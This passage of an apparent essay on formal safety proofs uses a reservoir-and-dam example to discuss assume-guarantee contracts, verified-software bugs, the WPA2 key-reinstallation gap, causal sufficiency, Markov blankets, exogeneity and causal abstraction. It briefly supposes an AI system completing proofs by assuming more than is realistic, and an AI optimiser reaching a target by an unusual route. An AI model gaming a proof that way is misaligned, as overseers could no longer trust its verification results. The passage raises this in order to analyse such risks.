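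The upstream dam's guarantee also depends on assumptions about its river and its gate. Composing the two dams' proofs therefore replaces the assumed limit on the lower dam's inflow with those assumptions and an assumed limit on the tributary's flow. Adding a third dam would move the assumptions further upstream, but the last of them would still be about rain and snow, which no component can guarantee.

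Sometimes two components each rely on the other. Suppose the upstream operator promises to release at most 1.5 in any hour, provided the lower reservoir has stayed within its limits up to the start of that hour. The lower dam's guarantee in turn depends on the upstream release. The reasoning is sound, not circular, because it works forward one hour at a time. The lower level starts within its limits, so the upstream release in the first hour is at most 1.5. That keeps the lower level within its limits until the second hour starts, and the same argument applies to each later hour.

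Suppose the operators of two dams on separate branches of a river each promise to release at most 2 in any hour in which the other does. If both release 3 in the same hour, neither has broken the promise. The two promises therefore don't guarantee that both releases are at most 2, because each depends on the other dam's release in the same hour. The composition formula gives a combined assumption that excludes exactly those hours in which both dams release more than 2, and somebody still has to establish that assumption.

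Promises about what happens eventually can fail in a similar way. If each operator promises to open a gate at some point provided the other does, both can keep their gates shut forever without breaking their promises. Sound circular reasoning needs a first step that doesn't depend on the loop, a delay somewhere in the loop, and guarantees whose violation would happen at a definite time. A first violation would then require an earlier one, which is impossible.

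### Bugs around verified software

Verified software gives some evidence of how often assumptions fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each keep copies of data consistent across several machines. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs.

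| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make an incorrect program pass |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once |

Many of these bugs were failed closures. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a client could see the reply to a message but not the message itself. The missing exactly-once requirement is more like the campsite case, because a system could meet a specification without it and still harm its users.

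None of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in the verified protocols, even though they spent more than eight months looking and searched specifically for protocol bugs. They found that mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well for what they covered.

It is less clear that the remaining risk lies mainly at the interface between verified and unverified parts. The study excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core verifiers, so it may have missed problems elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it around those bugs, so it might do worse on others.

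In 2026, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reached a similar conclusion about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. It argued that formal specifications are a great starting point but are rarely complete, and that working code is only as solid as the assumptions of its programmers, whether people or language models. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support it.

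### A gap between two proofs

WPA2, a standard for protecting Wi-Fi connections, has two main parts. In the first, the four-way handshake, a device and an access point exchange messages to agree on a secret key. The second part encrypts data using that key and a counter that must never repeat a value under the same key. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays messages. Others proved that the encryption is secure provided the counter values never repeat. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, noted that apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack in over a decade.

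Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found an attack. If an attacker blocks a confirmation near the end of the handshake, the access point resends the previous message. The device then installs the same key again, which resets the counter to zero. Counter values repeat under that key, and the attacker can use the repetition to decrypt traffic.

The attack disproved neither theorem. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the handshake proof still seemed correct, and that the critical problem was that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together. In contract terms, the encryption assumes that no counter value repeats, but the handshake guarantees only that the key is secret. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent counter values from repeating, so the composition check fails. The encryption proofs stated the assumption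 explicitly, but nobody had shown that the handshake met it.

In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) later built the first model detailed enough to reveal the attacks, and used it to prove that the patched protocol meets its security claims. The model includes the handshake, the encryption, several other mechanisms and the interactions among them. They analyzed these together instead of composing separate proofs, because the standard is more than three thousand pages long and its mechanisms interact so subtly that they saw "little hope for modular reasoning". Enlarging the model worked, but the attacks had already shown which details it needed.

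### Checking assumptions while the system runs

An engineer who can't prove an assumption may be able to monitor it. Benveniste and colleagues call such a monitor an *observer*, and explain that software can generate one from a formal contract and build it into the running system. An observer tests the environment against the assumption and the component against the guarantee. A failed test shows that the environment or the component has violated the contract, but a passed test doesn't prove that both satisfy it. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs, because the environment may react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which could invalidate the cars' earlier safety record.

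What a monitor detects depends on what it measures. In the debris example, the gate passes only 1.5 while the inflow is 2. A gauge in the river will read 2 every hour, which is within the assumed limit, so a monitor that relies on the gauge will not raise an alarm before the dam overflows.

Another monitor might calculate the inflow by adding the release the controller requested to the change in level. After the first hour the level has risen by 0.5 despite a request for 3, so the monitor calculates an inflow of 3.5 and raises an alarm. The alarm identifies the wrong cause, but the operators have nine hours before the level reaches 100. If the real inflow were 0.5, the level would fall by 1, the calculated inflow would be exactly 2, and the monitor would raise no alarm even though the gate was blocked. It would also raise no alarm in ordinary operation, when the controller never requests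 more than 1.

The operators could do better by testing the gate regularly. A test release of 2 would show that the gate has the capacity the refined contract requires, without flooding the campsite. But they would only think to run this test if they had identified the gate's capacity as an assumption. And if nobody has thought of the campsite, measuring level, inflow and release will not reveal that the controller is flooding it.

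### Assumptions nobody has thought of

Software can do much of the bookkeeping that contracts require. Benveniste and colleagues used a prototype tool to derive suppliers' contracts automatically from the overall requirements for a parking garage. They describe the example as simple but much too complex to handle by hand. AI that writes proofs should make it easier to verify each component against its contract. But every additional component can interact with all the others. Ten components form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and any pair could have a problem like the one in WPA2.

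If an AI system is allowed to write a component's assumptions as well as its proof, its easiest way to complete the proof is to assume more, so someone has to judge whether the assumptions are realistic.

Benveniste and colleagues report that industrial projects often fail because nobody fully described the environment. Typical omissions include failure modes and interference through shared resources. They found that writing contracts helps people notice incompatibilities earlier, because they have to state their assumptions. But the formal definitions allow any set of behaviours as an assumption, and contain no test of whether the assumption covers everything that matters. An engineer could add McCarthy's catch-all, that nothing else prevents the dam from working. The contract would then be correct, but nobody could check whether the environment satisfies it.

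A better approach is to describe an assumption by its effect on the model. "The gate can pass at least 2" covers debris, ice, rust and a broken motor, even if the engineer thought of none of them. We could also define inflow as whatever raises the level in an hour, apart from the effect of the gate. The limit of 2 would then cover rain, snowmelt and a landslide that pushes the water up. But someone has to justify that limit for every cause it covers. Fifty years of river records may support it for rain and snowmelt, but they are no evidence about landslides, and an engineer who has never thought of landslides won't notice that the evidence is missing.

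## Can causal structure show that an omitted variable is irrelevant?

An engineer who has never thought of landslides can't assess them, but may still be able to say what kind of omitted variable could affect a conclusion. Causal modelling has three criteria for this: causal sufficiency, Markov blankets and exogeneity. All three depend on how an omitted variable connects to the modelled ones, which is easiest to see on a graph.

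### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point, so the reservoir's level gets a separate node for each hour. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its *parents*. A probability distribution fits the graph if it is a product with one factor per variable:

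$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In the reservoir, the level determines what the controller requests. The request and the gate's capacity determine the release. The level, the inflow and the release determine the next level. A storm may affect both the inflow and the gate's capacity.

*d-separation* is a rule for reading independence off such a graph. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, define it in terms of paths, which may run along the arrows or against them. Knowing the values of a set of variables $Z$ blocks a path in either of two cases:

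- $Z$ contains a variable on the path at which two arrows do not meet head to head.
- Two arrows on the path meet head to head at a variable, and $Z$ contains neither that variable nor anything downstream of it.

If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given $Z$. For example, the path from inflow to capacity runs through the storm, so the two are independent once we know whether there was a storm. The request and the capacity both have arrows into the release, so observing the release can make them dependent. If we see that only 1.5 came out, knowing that the controller requested 3 lets us infer something about the capacity that we couldn't infer from the request alone.

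### Causal sufficiency and the missing storm

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines a set of variables as *causally sufficient* if it contains every direct common cause of any two of its members. A model that meets this condition can omit anything that influences only one of its variables, because that variable's random variation can include the omitted influence. The model still has to get that variation right. The original reservoir model didn't, because it set the release equal to the request, with no variation.

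Suppose a storm has a probability of 0.1, always causes both high inflow and a blocked gate, and is the only cause of either. High inflow and a blocked gate then each have a probability of 0.1, and because they always occur together, their joint probability is also 0.1. A model that omits the storm and treats the two as independent gets both individual probabilities right, but it gives their joint probability as $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which is ten times too low. If the dam's owner tolerates a risk of up to 0.02, a verifier using this model would approve a dam whose risk is five times that limit.

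The same mistake led to the earlier figure of $10^{-22}$ for an eleven-hour blockage. Debris affects only one piece of equipment, but in a graph with a node for each hour, the debris is a common cause of every release until a crew removes it.

A modeller can leave out the storm without making this mistake by recording that high inflow and a blocked gate occur together with probability 0.1. A nondeterministic model avoids the problem because its proof covers every combination of inflow and capacity within their ranges, however strongly a storm links them. The proof therefore requires correct ranges but not causal sufficiency.

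Many methods for learning causal graphs from data assume causal sufficiency by default, which means they treat any common cause that isn't in the model as absent. This is a closed-world assumption about causes. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* says it posits the "simplest imaginable" situation and often makes the model unrealistic. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls the assumption "inevitably violated", because nobody can observe every variable.

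### Markov blankets

The *Markov blanket* of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of everything else in the graph. It consists of the variable's parents, its children and the other parents of its children. If we stop the graph at the next hour's level, that level has no children, so its blanket is the current level, the inflow and the release. These three determine the next level exactly, so learning about the storm or the debris wouldn't improve the calculation.

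A modeller who wants to predict one variable may therefore omit everything outside its blanket, provided the values in the blanket are known. In a safety proof they aren't known, because the proof is about the future. It has to cover every release that might occur, and debris affects which releases those are. The blanket shows that debris can affect the level only through the release, not that debris is irrelevant.

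That is still useful, and it explains why the assumption that the gate can pass at least 2 worked without a list of causes. If an engineer could defend a limit on every variable in the blanket, the proof would cover all outside causes, named or not, provided the blanket is complete. Water seeping into the reservoir from a neighbouring lake, for example, would be another parent of the next level, and limits on the river and the gate wouldn't cover it.

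### Three kinds of exogeneity

Economists often want to take some variable $x$ as given and model only how another variable $y$ responds to it. Engle, Hendry and Richard, in *Exogeneity* (1983), set out when this is legitimate. They split the joint distribution into two parts with separate parameters:

$$f(x,y)=f(y\mid x;\lambda_1)\,f(x;\lambda_2).$$

- $x$ is *weakly exogenous* if the quantities of interest depend only on $\lambda_1$, and the values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ don't restrict each other. An analyst can then estimate those quantities without modelling where $x$ comes from.
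- $x$ is *strongly exogenous* if, in addition, past values of $y$ don't help to predict $x$ once we know the past values of $x$. An analyst can then forecast $x$ first and use the result to forecast $y$.
- $x$ is *super exogenous* if it is weakly exogenous and $\lambda_1$ also stays the same when somebody changes the way $x$ comes about. An analyst can then use the model to predict the results of a new policy.

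The inflow to the lower of two dams isn't strongly exogenous if the upstream operator adjusts releases based on the lower reservoir's level, because the inflow then depends on that level.

Only super exogeneity covers interventions. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, argues that it amounts to a simple equation,

$$P(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid x),$$

where $do(x)$ means that somebody sets $x$ from outside instead of merely observing it. Suppose human operators ran the dam for years and made full releases only during storms, which occur a tenth of the time. Campers are never at the campsite in a storm, and are there half the time otherwise. The records then show that no full release ever flooded anyone. A new controller that makes full releases regardless of the weather would flood campers in $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45$ percent of them. The records are accurate, but the relation between releases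 and harm held only under the old operators. Since installing a controller changes how releases come about, a safety proof that relies on past records needs super exogeneity, and the weaker forms won't do.

### Which omissions are harmless?

Whether an omission matters depends on what the model is for as well as on where the omitted variable sits in the graph.

| Omitted variable | Example | For prediction | For intervention | For harm |
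|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator, between two modelled variables | The motor between request and release | Harmless | Harmless while the motor works as before | Matters if people care about the mediator itself |
| Common cause of two modelled variables | The storm behind high inflow and a blocked gate | Harmless if the model keeps the correlation | Can mislead | Can mislead, since storms also keep campers away |
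| Common effect of two modelled variables | An alarm that high inflow or a blocked gate sets off | Harmless unless it determined which data people kept | Harmless, with the same exception | Matters if the effect is itself harmful |
| Pure effect, with no influence on the model | The flooded campsite | Harmless | Harmless | Can hide the whole harm |

The storm example shows that a model can predict correctly and still be wrong about interventions. A modeller who sees that high inflow and blocked gates occur together might draw an arrow from inflow to gate. That model predicts their joint frequency correctly, but it also implies that diverting the river would keep the gate clear. In fact, the storm would still block the gate with probability 0.1.

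Selecting data by a common effect can make independent causes look related. Suppose high inflow and a blocked gate are independent, each with probability 0.1, and either one sets off an alarm. Operators log only the hours when the alarm sounds. In those hours, the gate is blocked a tenth of the time when inflow is high, but always when inflow is not high, because only a blocked gate could then have set off the alarm. An analyst who uses only the log would conclude that high inflow helps prevent blockages.

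Pure effects are the most worrying for a safety proof. A pure effect $v$ appears in the product formula only in the factor $P(v\mid\text{parents of }v)$. To remove $v$ from the model, we sum this factor over all values of $v$, which always gives 1, so the distribution of the other variables doesn't change, with or without interventions. All three criteria therefore allow a modeller to omit the campsite. They were designed to protect inferences about the modelled variables, so they can help with omitted causes but not with omitted effects. To find omitted effects, someone has to follow the arrows forward from the system's outputs and ask which consequences matter to people.

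### The regress

The main objection to these criteria is that each refers to a larger graph that already contains the omitted variable. Causal sufficiency is a claim about every common cause, including those outside the model. A Markov blanket screens its target from all other variables in a particular graph. Pearl points out that an intervention such as $do(x)$ "requires a causal model for its definition".

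To check that no common cause of inflow and capacity is missing, an engineer needs a larger graph that includes candidate causes. But the larger graph may also be missing one, so it needs the same check. Savage's test for an adequate small world had this problem too.

The objection is correct, but the criteria are still useful. With them, an engineer doesn't need a complete model of what lies outside the boundary, only one claim about it, for instance that nothing affects both the inflow and the gate. That claim is easier to argue about, and an engineer who can't establish it may still be able to bound how strong a hidden common cause could be.

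Engineers can sometimes make the claim true by randomizing. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the operators make a test release in a given hour. Nothing outside the model can then be a common cause of the test and its result, because only the coin causes the test. The average difference between test hours and other hours is due to the release, whatever the engineers have left out. Randomizing is the best answer to the regress because it requires no list of hidden causes. But it reveals only the effects that somebody measures, and only under the conditions in which the tests took place. It also can't be used on causes that nobody can control, such as storms.

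### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

The regress would end if the world were already divided by boundaries that a modeller could find. Some neuroscientists and philosophers have treated Markov blankets as such boundaries. They build on Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living things resist disorder, and place a blanket at the boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

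Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses what they call a Pearl blanket, which is a feature of a scientist's graph, with a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a physical boundary. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't imply that Friston blankets exist.

Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. The hammer is therefore in the Markov blanket of the brain's command, as another parent of the same child, even though it isn't part of the patient. Likewise, in the reservoir, the Markov blanket of the gate's capacity includes the controller's request, so it doesn't match the physical boundary of the gate.

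Bruineberg and colleagues also note that a modeller has to choose what is inside before identifying a blanket, and that conditional independence is "itself model-relative". For example, adding the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons changes which variables are in the blanket.

In defense of the free energy principle, *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and cites results that in a very general class of random systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. But if nearly every system has a blanket, finding one is no evidence that a particular boundary is safe. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), which is sympathetic to the approach, says that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems "and nothing else".

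Knowing the state of a system's visible boundary may not make the inside independent of the outside. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) tested this on simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. The inside of a spot still depended on the outside after conditioning on either the flow of material across the spot's edge or the concentration there. A thick band around the spot is a better candidate for a screening boundary, but diffusion produces such bands around any region, so they don't pick out the spot. Engineers therefore have reason not to assume that variables beyond a dam wall or the edge of a computer network are irrelevant.

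### What data can and cannot reveal

Another reply to the regress is that omitted variables leave traces in data, as they do in the storm example. The model that treats high inflow and a blocked gate as independent predicts that they will coincide on about one day in a hundred. They will actually coincide on ten, so a few months of data would refute the model.

Data can even point to a common cause that nobody has named. Suppose snowmelt raises the inflow and autumn leaves block the gate. The records show that high inflow and blockages tend to occur together, but that snowmelt is unrelated to blockages and leaf fall is unrelated to inflow. If high inflow caused blockages, blockages would be more common during snowmelt. If blockages caused high inflow, high inflow would be more common when leaves fall. The records show neither pattern, so the remaining explanation is a hidden cause of both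 high inflow and blockages.

An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference searches for patterns like this one and marks the arrow ends that the data don't determine. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) notes that such methods don't, in general, identify the hidden variable itself. Methods that identify it rely on strong assumptions. One set of assumptions in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) is that every hidden variable has at least three measured effects and that no measured variable influences another. The reservoir violates the second assumption because inflow affects the level.

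The snowmelt argument also assumes *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Averin and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose

$$Y=\alpha X+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad Z=\beta Y-\alpha\beta X+\varepsilon_Z,$$

where the two noise terms are independent of $X$ and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Z=\beta\varepsilon_Y+\varepsilon_Z$. $X$ influences $Z$ along two routes, but the influences cancel, so the data show no relation between them.

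Control systems are designed to produce such exact cancellation, so it need not be a rare coincidence. The better a controller works, the less we can learn from its records about the dangers it prevents. If a controller always released exactly as much water as came in, the level would never change, and the records would show no relation between inflow and level. That relation would reappear if the gate failed.

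When data are limited, a test can also miss a real dependence, and this becomes more likely the more variables it has to hold fixed. For a safety proof, missing a real dependence is more dangerous than detecting a false one, because it removes a real influence from the graph. Rare causes may not appear in the data at all. If a certain kind of storm has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring each year, the chance that fifty years of records contain none is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 percent.

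Other omissions would escape detection even with unlimited data. A hidden cause of a single measured variable can look like random variation. An unmeasured variable that affects nothing else in the model doesn't change the distribution of the measured variables, because its conditional probabilities sum to 1. Data can therefore show that a boundary is wrong, but a boundary that passes every test may still be inadequate. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* notes that infinitely many causal models with different hidden variables can explain the same distribution.

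### What a capable agent has to know

If people can't find the omitted variables, perhaps a capable AI system has already learned them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to support this hope. They consider an agent that pursues goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. Its chance of success on each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query such an agent can then reconstruct the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

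$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. For example, the agent might choose between repeating an action and getting a certain result at most $k$ times, or repeating it and getting that result more than $k$ times. Its choice indicates which is more likely, and the value of $k$ at which the choice switches gives an estimate of the result's probability. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents this way and use them in safety work, including proposals like Dalrymple and colleagues'.

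The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a clear gate becomes blocked with probability 0.01 in an hour. For a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps, the error bound is about 0.014, so the theorem is consistent with an agent that acts as if blockages never happened. The bound falls below 0.01 only when goals reach about 200 steps. For a one-in-a-million event, goals must reach about two million steps before the bound falls below the event's probability.

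The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables without this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, but the goals in its proof still refer to the underlying states. An agent may achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. So to extract a model that includes debris, someone has to write goals about debris, which requires having thought of it.

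Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to a criterion of relevance. They study agents that could be in any of several environments and aren't told which. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. The agent's memory doesn't need to distinguish them if one action is good enough in both.

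Suppose the owner wants to store as much water as possible without an overflow. The best policy is to keep the reservoir nearly full if the gate is clear, and to start drawing the water down early if it is blocked. An agent that does well in both cases must have learned something about the gate, even if nobody mentioned debris. If the owner cares only about avoiding an overflow, drawing the water down early works in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about the gate.

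This result assumes that the agent does well in both environments, and somebody would have to test the agent with a blocked gate to confirm that. It also covers only differences that are relevant to the goals the agent was given. An agent whose goals concern only the reservoir can be optimal without storing anything about the campsite.

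## When does a coarse model faithfully represent a finer one?

Models can leave out detail by summarising it, as well as by omitting whole variables. The reservoir model uses a single number, the level, to represent many possible arrangements of water. This is harmless as long as all arrangements with the same level respond the same way to the inflow and the gate. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes that condition precise by comparing a coarse model with a finer model of the same system.

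### Total cholesterol

There are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so the effect of a change in total blood cholesterol depends on which kind changed. This explains why, as *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) recounts, some diet experiments found that raising the total increased the risk of heart disease and others found that it lowered the risk. Doctors once thought that the total itself was an important cause of the disease.

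Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with invented numbers.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In an imaginary population, 40 percent of people have high LDL and, independently, 20 percent have high HDL, so about 61 percent of those with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. A coarse model with this figure is exactly right about untreated people. But if a doctor brings a patient's total to medium, the risk becomes either 10 or 80 percent, depending on the treatment.

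Randomizing protects against hidden common causes, but it doesn't help here. A trial of one drug would measure the effect of the mix of LDL and HDL that drug produces, and the results wouldn't show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

Total cholesterol is an adequate summary for predicting a disease if the mix of HDL and LDL makes no difference to the risk at a given total. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines set the risk of heart disease at 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so a doctor could predict heart disease from the total alone. The total would still be inadequate for predicting another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL.

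### Two routes to the same prediction

Let $\tau$ be the function that summarises a fine state, for example by adding up LDL and HDL. Let $\omega$ be a function that translates each intervention on the fine model into an intervention on the coarse one. There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of a fine intervention $i$. We can carry out $i$ in the fine model and summarise what happens, or we can translate $i$ and carry out the translation in the coarse model. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an *exact transformation* of the fine one if both routes give the same probabilities for every allowed intervention:

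$$\tau\bigl(P_{\text{fine}}^{\,do(i)}\bigr)=P_{\text{coarse}}^{\,do(\omega(i))}.$$

A coarse model faithfully represents a finer one when summarising and intervening *commute*, meaning that doing them in either order gives the same result. Total cholesterol fails this test because "raise LDL only" and "raise HDL only" both translate into "set the total to medium", so the coarse model makes a single prediction for two interventions that have different effects.

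Rubenstein and colleagues also require $\omega$ to preserve order, so that if one intervention adds something to another, its translation also adds something to the other's translation. Without this rule, a fine system with no intervention could correspond to a coarse model with one.

They proved that a modeller can always omit some variables and keep the coarse model exact. The modeller can drop a pure effect, such as the campsite, as the causal criteria also allow. If the fine model has no causal loops, the modeller can also drop any variable on which nobody intervenes, such as the storm, provided the coarse model allows correlated noise terms.

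A model that uses only averages can also be exact. Suppose rain in several valleys feeds several reservoirs, and each reservoir's level is a weighted sum of the rainfall in the valleys plus noise. A model of only the average rainfall and the average level is exact if a unit of rain adds the same total to the reservoir levels whichever valley it falls in. This holds even if all the rain ends up in one reservoir, so an exact model can hide how unevenly the water is distributed.

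These results hold only for a fixed list of interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues point out that a longer list would make their examples inexact. A modeller can drop the gate's motor if nobody interferes with it. Once a maintenance crew can switch the motor off, the coarse model lacks an intervention that people can carry out. This restriction is serious for a capable AI system, because the system may find interventions its designers did not list.

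### Closing the loopholes

The definition of an exact transformation is too permissive. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that it can hold between two unrelated models, such as models of a dam and a bakery. Suppose each model gives all its probability to one set of background conditions, and the only allowed "intervention" is to do nothing. If $\tau$ maps every state of the dam to the one state that occurs in the bakery, the two routes agree, and the bakery model counts as a summary of the dam model. The same construction also makes the dam model a summary of the bakery model.

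Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed a series of stricter definitions.

| Definition | What it adds | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | For every distribution over the fine model's background conditions, some coarse distribution must make the routes agree | Models that match only because a convenient distribution hides their differences |
| $\tau$-abstraction | The summary $\tau$ determines how interventions translate, and every coarse state summarises some fine state | Arbitrary translations, and "coarse" models with possibilities that the fine model lacks |
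| Strong abstraction | Every intervention on the coarse variables has a counterpart in the fine model | Coarse variables that nobody can set separately |
| Constructive abstraction | Each coarse variable summarises its own group of fine variables | Coarse variables whose groups overlap |

For example, a coarse model of a picture might count the black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. Those halves overlap, so nobody can make one count 5,000 and the other 0. The model can be a $\tau$-abstraction of the picture but not a strong one.

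Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive under a few minor technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that aren't.

The first repair matters most for safety. A model without debris could count as an exact transformation of a model with debris if the finer model gave debris a probability of zero. A uniform transformation must also work for distributions in which debris occurs.

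### Measuring the error

Few scientific models satisfy any of these definitions exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes end up. Let $M(u,i)$ be the state that a model reaches under background conditions $u$ and intervention $i$, and let $d$ be a measure of distance between coarse states. The error is

$$\max_{i,\,u}\; d\bigl(\tau(M_{\text{fine}}(u,i)),\; M_{\text{coarse}}(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\bigr),$$

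where $\tau_U$ translates the background conditions in whichever way makes the error smallest. The error is zero exactly when the coarse model is a $\tau$-abstraction. In the cholesterol example, if we treat the risk itself as the outcome, the best single prediction for a medium total is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.35 whichever treatment the doctor uses.

Beckers and colleagues argue that judging a model by its worst-case error is often too strict. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't usually do it by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. If we know how people tend to carry out an intervention, we can use the average error instead. Suppose nine treatments out of ten reach a medium total cholesterol through high HDL. A model that predicts a risk of 0.1 is then wrong by 0.07 on average, although its worst error is 0.7.

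I think safety proofs should use the worst-case error unless there is good evidence for the distribution over which the error is averaged. An AI system that optimises the total has no reason to reach it in the usual way, so the average error is little help in predicting the method it will choose.

The error also depends on $d$. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of $d$ to the modeller, who can give zero weight to variables they don't care about. An engineer who gives the campsite zero weight can report a tiny error for a model that gets every flood there wrong.

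Recent work makes these measurements more specific. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) defines a separate error for each level of causal question. Separate errors suit the cholesterol model, which has no error about untreated people but a large one about treatment. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors across both environments and interventions, so a good score in one environment is no longer enough.

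### Sound abstraction

Verification researchers use a weaker, one-directional requirement. A *sound abstraction* overapproximates the fine model, so its states can be coarser, but it must allow everything the fine model can do.

A sound model of total cholesterol would give the risk at a medium total as "0.1 or 0.8". Spirtes and Scheines say that, without further information, the full range is the most informative answer. A doctor can't use the range to choose a treatment, but it does guarantee that the risk is at most 0.8.

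Dalrymple and colleagues define sound abstraction in a footnote to their framework. We can run the fine system for one step and then describe the result in coarse terms, or we can describe the starting state in coarse terms and then run the coarse model for one step. The abstraction is sound if, for every starting state of the fine system, the second procedure allows every result that the first one does.

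In symbols, let $X$ be the set of fine states and $A$ the set of coarse ones. The fine dynamics $f : X \to \Delta(X)$ and the coarse dynamics $g : A \to \Delta(A)$ each return a probability distribution over the next state. The relation $a : X \to \mathcal{P}(A)$ returns all the coarse descriptions that fit a fine state. The condition is

$$f \mathbin{;} a \;\preceq\; a \mathbin{;} g,$$

where the semicolon means "and then", and $\preceq$ means that the right side allows at least as much as the left.

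Leaving probabilities aside, a safety proof about the coarse model $g$ carries over to the fine system $f$ if every dangerous state of $f$ has at least one forbidden coarse description. Suppose we have proved that $g$ never reaches a forbidden description, but $f$ could reach a dangerous state. Choose a forbidden description of that state. By soundness, $g$ can reach this description in one step from some description of the previous fine state. It can reach that one from a description of the state before, and so on back to the start. So $g$ has a run that ends in a forbidden description, which contradicts the proof.

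A proof about a merely accurate model doesn't carry over in this way. Suppose a learned model predicts the reservoir's next level perfectly, except in the one hour in a thousand when the gate jams. A proof about this model doesn't cover those hours, which are when an overflow is most likely. A sound model, however, can be very imprecise. The original reservoir model predicts the next level only to within a range of 2, and this doesn't weaken the proof.

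Engineers can sometimes make an accurate model sound by widening its predictions. If they know that the next level is never more than 0.2 outside the predicted range, they can extend the range by 0.2 at each end and check the proof again. The controller still prevents an overflow, because the level falls by at least 0.8 an hour whenever it is at 95 or above. This method requires a bound on the worst-case error, because an average error of 0.2 could include a rare error of 50.

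### Two linked basins

The argument for carrying a proof over assumed that the coarse model is sound and that the specification forbids at least one description of every dangerous state. The second assumption can fail even when the coarse model is perfect.

Suppose the reservoir consists of two basins joined by a channel. Each basin holds 50, and the gate can draw water from both. The model tracks only the total. Until water spills, the total rises by the inflow and falls by the release, however the water is divided between the basins, so the model's equation is exact. The old proof shows that the total stays below 100.

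Now suppose that most of the inflow enters the first basin and the channel is slow. The first basin would have to hold 60 while the second holds 20, so the first overflows even though the proof allows the total of 80. If each basin held 40, the total would also be 80, but neither would overflow. Both situations have the same description in the coarse model, so nobody can state "neither basin overflows" in its terms.

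One remedy is to cap the total at 50, because then neither basin can hold more than 50. This is safe but leaves half the storage unused. Another remedy is to add a variable for the difference between the amounts in the two basins.

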